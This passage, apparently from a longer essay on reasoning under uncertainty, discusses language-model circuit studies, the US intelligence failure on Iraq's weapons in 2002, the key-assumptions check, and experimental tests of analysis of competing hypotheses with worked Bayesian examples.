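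The usual way of scoring circuits can hide such details. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. In the largest Pythia model, scoring the common core this way raised its accuracy by 85 points, so a badly incomplete circuit looked nearly perfect.

The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

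### Whether the two papers conflict

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and their measurements are compatible. Both found that many sets of connections can do the same task, so neither supports calling any one set the mechanism. They differ over what counts as a separate mechanism. Chen and colleagues infer that circuits with different connections use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that this inference is unsafe, at least for copying, because such circuits can behave almost identically.

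Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results are consistent with a model containing several independent routes to the same answer, but could also come from a search that picks arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. They think that only ablating several circuits would settle the question.

The two Mary and John circuits would suit such an experiment. A researcher could leave the 96 shared connections in place and remove the connections unique to one circuit, then those unique to the other, then both sets. If the circuits are independent routes, the model should still perform the task after either removal alone but fail when both sets are removed. If the shared connections account for most of the performance, the model should still perform the task in all three cases.

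## Iraq's weapons in 2002, and the key-assumptions check

When two explanations of a circuit fit the same results, a researcher can usually run another experiment. Intelligence analysts often can't, because they depend on reports others collected about a government trying to hide things, and they may wait years to learn who was right. The American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 is a useful case because investigators later learned the answer and described at length how the analysts had missed it.

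A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question. In the October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to make one by 2007 to 2009. Most of the agencies also judged that Iraq was already "reconstituting" its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stocks of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

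### Nineteen days

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the agencies wrote the estimate. Senators began asking for one on 9 September 2002, during the debate about going to war. Work started by 12 September, and the heads of the agencies approved the text on 1 October, although estimates typically took three to six months. To save time, the four officers in charge borrowed language from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. One senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

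The agencies had little new evidence. Most of what they knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the Gulf War of 1991. United Nations inspectors had supplied much of the rest until they left in 1998, and after that the United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on the weapons. In 1991 the analysts had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they did not want to underestimate it again.

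The committee concluded that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. For example, Iraq had never fully accounted for its old chemical weapons, so analysts had reason to suspect that it had kept some, but they did not have enough information to write that Iraq "has" such weapons.

### Two readings of the aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment rested mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The agencies learned of the attempt in 2001 and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium for a bomb by spinning it, as a gas, inside a fast-turning tube called a rotor. The CIA decided that the tubes were rotors. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed, and both thought the alloy, the price and the exact measurements Iraq demanded were excessive for anything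 else. The army's experts on conventional weapons supported this reading, advising that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. They had the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were too narrow for centrifuge rotors, and their walls were too thick. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed, and added in its dissent that Iraq was seeking very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that did not suggest centrifuges, and had taken unusually little care to keep the purchase secret. INR concluded that the known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear programme. It did not conclude that Iraq had no programme at all.

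All the agencies accepted that the tubes *could* be made into centrifuges. That agreement carried more weight than it should have. Tubes bought for rockets could be made into centrifuges too, so the fact had little diagnosticity. The estimate also treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes without the exacting measurements.

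The CIA also had the tubes spun at high speed to see whether they would survive, and did not invite the Department of Energy to take part. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The spinning was a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense, but a poor one, because a tube made for a rocket might also survive.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Iraqi engineers had demanded exact measurements because their rockets were inaccurate and their managers wanted quick results. But shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes it had made itself for the same rockets, which makes it less clear why it had needed the better ones.

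The Department of Energy's analysts dissented on the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied on other purchases, activity at suspect sites and the movements of nuclear scientists, which were much weaker evidence. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, notes that nobody pressed them to explain this, since their conclusion matched everyone else's. He suspects that they believed reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa because a technical fault had kept them from receiving a CIA message that discredited those reports.

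### Curveball

The agencies also judged that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. They based this almost entirely on the account of one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

German intelligence largely kept Americans from meeting Curveball, and the only one who met him before the war came away doubtful. The DIA passed on his reports without vetting him, and analysts at other agencies read American summaries of German summaries. According to Jervis, some CIA officers who handled such reports thought the analysts could best judge a source, by seeing whether his information fitted what they already knew. Many of the analysts did not realise that anyone was relying on them for this. Judging Curveball this way was circular in any case, because his story seemed credible when it matched the prevailing view, and then seemed to support that view. His story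 may have matched so well because he had read about Iraq's weapons on the internet.

Curveball's reports on biological weapons also seem to have led analysts of Iraq's chemical programme to raise their own estimates. Jervis points out that this is not absurd, since a government making one kind of forbidden weapon is more likely to be making another. But the analysts did not state this reasoning, so nobody could see how much depended on Curveball telling the truth.

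Doubts about him grew after the estimate came out. One CIA officer said he had warned the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations in February 2003. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* that the officer remembered Tenet replying "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet did not recall any such warning.

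### Nothing found, so well hidden

Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and analysts used this to explain why they were seeing so little in 2002. They wrote in the estimate that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception". The Senate committee found no clear evidence of a large campaign to hide weapons. The analysts' explanation was circular, because they had inferred the hiding from the same missing weapons it was supposed to explain.

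The same assumption affected how collectors and analysts judged people. They tended to value informants who described weapons and to regard those who denied that Iraq had any as liars or as too junior to know. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a suspected biological site, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience.

Some simple arithmetic shows what a failed search should do. The odds that Iraq has weapons, after inspectors find nothing, are

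new odds = old odds × (chance of finding nothing if there are weapons) / (chance of finding nothing if there are none)

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that Iraq has weapons, and thinks Iraq could hide them from a search six times in ten. If there are no weapons, the inspectors are certain to find nothing. After a search that finds nothing, the odds fall to 4 × 0.6 / 1 = 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. An analyst who assumes that Iraq would always hide its weapons successfully replaces 0.6 with 1 and stays at 80%. These figures are invented, but no realistic figures would make an empty search raise the odds, because inspectors can't be more likely to find nothing where there are weapons than where there are none.

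A circuit researcher who blames a failed ablation on backup heads needs separate evidence of them for the same reason.

The committee found a related problem that it called layering, in which analysts built judgments on earlier judgments and dropped the doubts along the way. The analysts thought a certain kind of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred from the presence of such a truck that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then judged, largely from that inference, that Iraq had renewed production and had as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Readers of the estimate saw only this last judgment. If each of three such steps had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the whole chain would have about a 34% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

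### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

Jervis, a political scientist who had studied an earlier CIA failure over Iran, thinks the official inquiries were mistaken to assume that a wrong answer must have come from bad reasoning. He agrees that the agencies made real errors and could have corrected many of them, but he argues that this would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam Hussein but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

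Jervis's main support is that nobody else did better. Every other intelligence service, including those of countries that opposed the war, apparently believed that Iraq had active programmes. Nobody inside or outside government proposed anything close to the explanation investigators now accept, that Saddam had given up most of his weapons but behaved as though he were hiding them. Jervis thinks this explanation would have seemed far-fetched and did not fit the available evidence better than the usual one. He still considers it a serious failure that the agencies never raised this possibility.

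The agreement among countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because their intelligence services did not work independently. They had relied on the same inspectors, and the Americans got Curveball's reports from the Germans. The argument also works less well for the tubes. Whether they suited a rocket was a technical question, and the Department of Energy answered it correctly with information that other agencies could have had. Yet its analysts still thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, as Jervis would predict. Better analysis could have corrected an important piece of evidence and still left most people believing the conclusion, though with less reason to be confident in it.

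Clearer wording would have helped too. The Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry, found that British officials read "likely" and "probable" as different degrees of confidence, while the analysts used them interchangeably. US agencies removed some of the doubt from the public version of their assessment. The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that".

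### Did politicians push the analysts?

The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors, though many people believe that the agencies told the Bush administration what it wanted to hear. The Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States, which the president had appointed, found none either, but it had no authority to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence. A 2005 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, objected that without such an investigation nobody could tell whether the agencies needed more pushing from the White House or had already received too much. Carnegie researchers had also noticed how abruptly the judgments changed. Early in 2002 the agencies agreed that they had no direct evidence of any remaining chemical or biological weapons, but by October they were certain that Iraq had them.

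Jervis had expected pressure to be the explanation, but changed his mind. The CIA adopted its view of the tubes in 2001, before the pressure became significant. The administration pressed the agencies at least as hard to find that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, but they refused. Pollack recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that, before Bush took office, the agencies had persuaded him and the rest of the Clinton administration that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes.

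Pressure probably did discourage analysts from reconsidering their conclusions. Inspectors were back in Iraq for months before the war and found nothing, but neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their conclusions, which the Butler Review called "odd". Jervis considers this lack of reassessment perhaps the best evidence of political influence. When one officer questioned the use of Curveball, his boss replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". A technique for challenging assumptions would have been little use to someone who had already decided that the answer no longer mattered.

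### Where structured techniques came from

A review published by the CIA blamed "untested, long-held assumptions" for much of the failure. People inside the agency had worried about such assumptions for years. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2023) recounts that in the 1990s Doug MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, promoted linchpin analysis, which required analysts to spell out the assumptions their argument depended on. He called these assumptions linchpins because he thought his colleagues disliked academic words.

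Sheen reviews Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the book that did most to turn these ideas into procedures. Heuer, a former CIA officer, drew on psychological research into how people form and keep beliefs. He accepted assumptions as long as analysts stated them and worked out how much their conclusions depended on them. He thought an analyst who already seemed to know the answer should ask what would change it, and then look for that.

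The techniques became official policy after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out alternative analysis where appropriate. A 2007 directive on analytic standards required analysts to distinguish their evidence from their assumptions and judgments. The DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) describes the techniques taught in its basic courses. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sets out twelve techniques, including the key-assumptions check, analysis of competing hypotheses, and several in which a team argues against the prevailing view.

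### The check, applied to the tubes

The key-assumptions check in the CIA primer has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Challenge each one by asking why it must be true and whether it holds in all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the judgment can't do without, and ask what conditions or information would make each of them fail.

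For the tubes, the judgment would be "Iraq is buying these tubes as centrifuge rotors, which is compelling evidence of a nuclear programme". The second and third steps might produce this list:

| Assumption | Why analysts believed it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes are a poor fit for rockets | The army's experts advised this | A known rocket with tubes of the same size and alloy |
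| Nobody would demand such exact measurements for a rocket | They seemed needlessly expensive | The specifications of similar rockets |
| Iraq would settle for an inferior centrifuge | It had built old designs without much foreign help | The number of machines it would need |
| Buying in secret means a forbidden use | Iraq used front companies | Front companies buying ordinary goods |

Analysts could have investigated all four in 2002. The Department of Energy had described Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket and given its dimensions in August 2001, but the army's two main rocket analysts said they did not know those dimensions. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa. A CIA officer proposed getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency rejected the idea because it already believed the tubes were for centrifuges.

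On the third assumption, a government laboratory had calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to make one bomb a year. No country secretly developing a bomb had ever run that many. On the fourth, the Senate committee found that Iraq routinely used front companies for legitimate imports, because official channels were slow and illicit ones made it easier for officials to take a cut.

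In the fourth step, the analysts could drop the assumptions about measurements and secrecy, which supported the judgment, but not the other two, which were essential to it. If the tubes fitted a rocket that Iraq already made, they might still have been for centrifuges, but they would no longer be "compelling evidence". The most useful result of the check would have been an instruction to look up that rocket's dimensions.

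This is easier to do with hindsight. In 2002 a team could have written the same list and marked the first assumption "well supported", since the army's experts had vouched for it. Jervis makes a similar point about larger assumptions, such as the belief that Saddam's refusal to cooperate meant he had something to hide. Analysts didn't defend these assumptions, because they seemed obviously true and nobody can re-examine everything. The last column of the table is therefore more useful than the middle one, because it gives people something to find out even if they don't yet doubt the assumption. Heuer also recommended having analysts from other fields review a draft, since they are more likely to notice what the specialists take for granted.

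### Does the check improve judgment?

Nobody used the key-assumptions check properly on Iraq, so the case did not test the technique. The CIA already taught new analysts to question key assumptions, but the Senate committee thought this was the first lesson they forgot. The agencies could also have used red teams and devil's advocates, but did not. The closest thing to an outside check on the tubes was a study by CIA contractors, who saw only what the CIA gave them, did not consult the other agencies, and finished in a day. The committee regarded the study as another example of people justifying what they already believed.

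The agencies have widely adopted structured techniques, but in 2016 RAND, a research institute, reported that they had made "little effort" to assess whether the techniques work, either in general or individually. RAND's own preliminary review of a small sample of intelligence reports found that those using the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. That is encouraging, but the analysts who chose to use them may already have been more open-minded or had more time, and considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make analysts right more often.

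To test the check properly, experimenters would give two groups of analysts the same files and a question whose answer the experimenters already knew. Only one group would use the check, and the experimenters would compare the groups' accuracy and confidence. If Jervis is right about Iraq, the difference in confidence would matter more than the difference in accuracy. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts rate each item of evidence against every explanation.

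## Analysis of competing hypotheses, and how it did in experiments

Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for intelligence analysts, and agencies taught it widely after failures such as misjudging Iraq's weapons. The CIA's 2009 primer describes it as highly effective when there is a lot of data, but cites no evidence for this. Psychologists have since tested ACH in controlled experiments, and people who used it did no better on most measures than people left to their own methods.

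### Eight steps

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, argued that most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. They overlook the fact that most of the same evidence would support other answers too. Heuer's alternative, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
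2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and note anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
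6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Say in advance what future observations would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer thought the third step mattered most. In it, analysts fill in the matrix across the rows, comparing one item of evidence with every hypothesis before moving to the next. His example, with invented evidence, asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets the same rating for every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate, so that row helps distinguish the hypotheses. The strongest entry against any hypothesis is an assumption,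 which the analyst should check in the sixth step.

Heuer also warned analysts not to drop a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet. If a government is hiding its plans well, analysts shouldn't expect to see evidence of them. In 1998 American intelligence reported no sign that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested. Heuer argued that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was concealing its preparations. That is plausible, but nobody used ACH on the question, so the case doesn't support his description of ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

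### Diagnosticity and Bayes' rule

Heuer explained diagnosticity with a medical example. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but it fits so many illnesses that it hardly helps a doctor choose between them. With two hypotheses, H1 and H2, the diagnostic ratio (also called the likelihood ratio) is the probability of the evidence under H1 divided by its probability under H2. The odds calculation for the inspectors' empty search in Iraq was an example of Bayes' rule, which extends to several items of evidence:

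new odds = old odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃ × …

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the items are independent once we know which hypothesis is true, so that learning one item doesn't help us predict the others.

ACH can give a different answer from Bayes' rule. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely and there are six independent items of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if H1 | Probability if H2 | Likelihood ratio | ACH rating for H1 | ACH rating for H2 |
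|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 5, each | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 for H1 | Consistent | Consistent |
| Item 6 | 10% | 40% | 4 to 1 against H1 | Inconsistent | Consistent |

By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ¼ = 8

The evidence therefore favours H1 by 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But an analyst who counts inconsistencies finds one against H1 and none against H2, and so picks H2. The fourth step makes this worse, because the analyst may delete the first five items for fitting both hypotheses.

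Counting would work if item 6 were practically impossible under H1, since it would then outweigh everything else. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but intelligence questions are usually about particular events, such as whether a country is building a weapon, which a single report can rarely settle.

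The answer also changes if the items aren't independent. If items 1 to 5 all repeat one informant's story, they should count only once. The odds are then 2 × ¼ = ½, and Bayes' rule favours H2 as well. So ignoring supporting evidence can lead to the right answer, but only by luck, because nothing in ACH prompts analysts to check for repetition. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found that people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

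The counting is more of a problem than the matrix. Heuer called the count a "rough ranking" and told analysts to make the final decision themselves. He also suggested that they could write in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If the items of evidence were independent, an analyst who did this would need only the starting odds to apply Bayes' rule.

Later versions of ACH use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues show how unreliable the totals can be. In one example, three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. They all give A a total of −5. But they differ over how strong an inconsistency has to be to be rated −2, so their totals for B are −6, −5 and −3. The first analyst ranks A above B, the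 second has a tie, and the third ranks B above A.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran an early comparison of ACH with less formal methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for ACH. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues call his results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to the other.

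Cheikes and colleagues then tested ACH's effect on bias directly. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them what caused the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, that static electricity ignited the powder, or that the gun captain planted a device. The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. Twelve participants used ACH and rated each item as they read it, while the other twelve rated all the items at the end.

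Confirmation bias would lead people who are more confident in an explanation to rate the next round of evidence as more favourable to it. The correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People gave more weight to evidence that suited the explanation they already preferred, but they very rarely took evidence against an explanation as evidence for it, or the reverse (14 of 984 ratings).

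The results looked different when the team separated people by experience:

| Participants | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Analysis experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH seems to have reduced bias among beginners but not among the people it was designed for. However, the result for beginners depends on 12 people, and the statistical test counted each of them nine times, once for each combination of round and explanation, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Lehner and colleagues published the same experiment in a journal in 2008, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

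ACH also changed how people misread irrelevant evidence. When people without ACH read meaning into an item that had no bearing on an explanation, they usually counted it as support (61 of 78 times). ACH users made this kind of mistake at least as often, but counted the item as support only about half the time (53 of 101). The tendency to see support did not depend on which explanation people favoured, so it was a different problem from confirmation bias.

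Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH with a scenario based on real intelligence about Iraq's weapons. As Karvetski and Mandel (2020) report in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, she found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.

In another experiment, the participants showed little bias for ACH to reduce. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, describe a trial in which Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case where the suspect looked guilty and let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, rated the evidence of innocence as more important, and lowered their estimates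 of guilt by similar amounts. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the matrix would help someone who was biased to begin with.

Dhami and colleagues' first study tested the layout of the matrix. They gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Someone who looked only at supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while someone who considered the evidence against each hypothesis would choose B. Overall, 57% chose A. Most people chose A when they saw the ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, or read the same information as text. Most chose B when the hypotheses were in rows. The researchers suggest that all the evidence about one hypothesis is easier to read across a row. This was a single task, but it casts doubt on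 the benefit of a feature that Heuer considered central.

In their second study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems without being asked to follow ACH's counting rule. Judging by their answers, 41 balanced the evidence for and against, 12 relied only on supporting evidence, and 9 relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who balanced both kinds changed their answer appropriately, compared with only a third of the nine who relied on contradictions. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion about the ACH rule, but most participants did not rely only on supporting evidence, which is the habit ACH was meant to correct. They may still have had the bias that Cheikes and colleagues found in how people rate evidence. This study could not have shown it, because the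 ratings came with the problem.

### Does ACH improve accuracy?

To measure accuracy, an experimenter needs a question with a known answer. Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem about a man from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (the base rate). They also knew how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe and which of them the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda but only 10% of the Acanda. Half the analysts had just received half a day of training in ACH and had to use it. The rest could use any method and received the training afterwards.

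The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent. The second and third columns below come from the same data. The second column counts a characteristic as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half of the tribe's members match the man on it. The third combines all 12 characteristics by Bayes' rule but ignores the base rates.

| Tribe (base rate) | Inconsistencies | Probability without base rates | Correct probability |
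|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda (5%) | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango (20%) | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda (30%) | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo (45%) | 7 | 15% | 31% |

Counting inconsistencies in this way produces a three-way tie and puts the Dengo last, although they are the second most likely tribe. Two of the characteristics count against all four tribes, but deleting them doesn't break the tie. An analyst who weighed the characteristics perfectly but forgot the base rates would choose the Acanda, the least likely tribe. Part of the problem is that the totals depend on how the analyst rates consistency.

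The analysts' estimates for each tribe were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, compared with 33 for random guesses. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The plausible range for the true difference ran from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage, so a large benefit on this kind of task is unlikely. ACH is meant mainly to rank hypotheses, but the two groups' rankings were about equally poor. Both groups' probabilities also added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% for the ACH group and 154% for the other.

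Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied the notes the same 50 analysts wrote while working. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing among the four tribes would produce about six correct answers in either group. The notes help to explain why ACH didn't do better. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took account of base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Twenty of the 25 ACH users also had tied hypotheses, compared with 3 of the 16 others who ranked all four tribes.

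Only five of the ACH users followed the rule of counting inconsistencies alone, while 19 combined evidence for and against. The experiment therefore tested what happens when an agency trains analysts in ACH and tells them to use it, rather than the procedure as Heuer wrote it. Agencies also depart from Heuer's procedure. A British Ministry of Defence handbook teaches analysts to score how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores, which is almost the reverse of counting inconsistencies. But following the rule more strictly would probably not have helped the analysts in this experiment, given the three-way tie in the table.

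ACH did help with one part of the task. The analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 for ACH users and 0.17 for the others. Comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis apparently helps people see which pieces matter. But ACH users who judged usefulness more accurately did not give more accurate probabilities, perhaps because the scoring discards much of what they had learned.

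### Vaguer evidence

Real analysts rarely have exact statistics, such as that 90% of a tribe is under 40, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with evidence more like that in an intelligence report. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, which called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants, with ratings for reliability and credibility. Participants first said what probability they attached to each phrase and rating, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude from their own beliefs.

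For example, one person might take "likely" to mean 75%, and think that a poorly rated informant is right 55% of the time and a top-rated one 95%. Suppose the background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, the poor informant agrees, and the good informant calls him a gang member. The odds that he is a street artist are

75/25 × 55/45 × 5/95 ≈ 0.19

That is a probability of about 16%.

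ACH users came no closer to the answers given by Bayes' rule than people without a technique. Across both groups, participants agreed with Bayes' rule about which answer was more likely only 65% of the time, and their probabilities were too close to 50%. The six cases formed three pairs, and the cases in each pair were identical except that the roles of gang member and street artist were swapped. Answers that should have matched differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, and this difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

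ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a person thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's statement should count equally for both hypotheses. On average, such statements moved the ACH scores about a third as far as a perfectly reliable statement did. The control group didn't fill in a matrix, so we don't know whether ACH caused this mistake or people would have made it anyway.

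Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin had people give probabilities before and after using ACH. Afterwards, the probabilities were less consistent with one another, and individual accuracy did not differ from a control group's. Averages across people were less accurate after ACH than before it, and the gap grew with the number of people averaged.

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, found six experiments, reported in seven articles. They concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help, and they advised agencies not to require it. Mandel worked on several of the experiments, so the review isn't fully independent. But Cheikes, Whitesmith and Maegherman worked separately from him and didn't find a reliable benefit for analysts either.

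The evidence that the method does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. In the tribes experiment, the differences in accuracy and in the probability totals favoured the control group but could have been due to chance. The before-and-after experiment found a clearer loss of coherence, while the graffiti experiment found little difference.

### What did improve accuracy

In the tribes experiment, correcting and combining the analysts' answers improved accuracy much more than changing how they worked. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging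 came from combining just three people.

Part of the improvement from averaging required no knowledge of the tribes. Answering 25% for every tribe would give an average error of 13.5 points, slightly better than the typical analyst's adjusted answers. Averaging many random guesses gives nearly the same flat answer, and it reduced error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random guesses, so their judgments must have contained some information that was hard to see in any one person's answers.

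Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares, for instance because several agencies relied on the same informant.

Training in probability may also help. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which Mandel taught analysts to draw trees that divide an imagined population into groups, such as people with and without a certain characteristic. The share of analysts who always chose the hypothesis to which they had given the higher probability rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% afterwards. This shows that their answers became more consistent with one another, but not whether they became more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel mention research on confirmation bias itself, including a finding that a single session with a training game reduced the bias for at least two months. Those studies did not test whether analysts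 who had played the game made better assessments at work.

### The case for keeping ACH

Defenders of ACH often argue that laboratory problems are too short and tidy to test it fairly. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. This doesn't quite follow, because Heuer designed ACH for situations with more evidence than a person can keep in mind, and a problem that fits on a page or two may not need it. But analysts showed no dependable improvement in the Iowa experiment, which had 60 items and conflicting expert testimony, in Whitesmith's realistic intelligence scenario, or in the graffiti cases, which had vague evidence. A chapter of Whitesmith's later book, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias works differently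 in intelligence analysis.

These experiments leave a bigger gap at the first step, because most of them supplied the hypotheses and so could not show whether ACH helps people think of the right one. On Iraq, nobody proposed the explanation that investigators now accept, so analysts could not have selected it using a matrix. Dhami, Belton and Mandel cite a small study of 27 junior engineers by Kretz and colleagues, in which those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using one of two other techniques. But the engineers had no experience of analysis, and some of those using the other techniques may have known ACH. It is still unknown whether a mixed group of experienced analysts would benefit.

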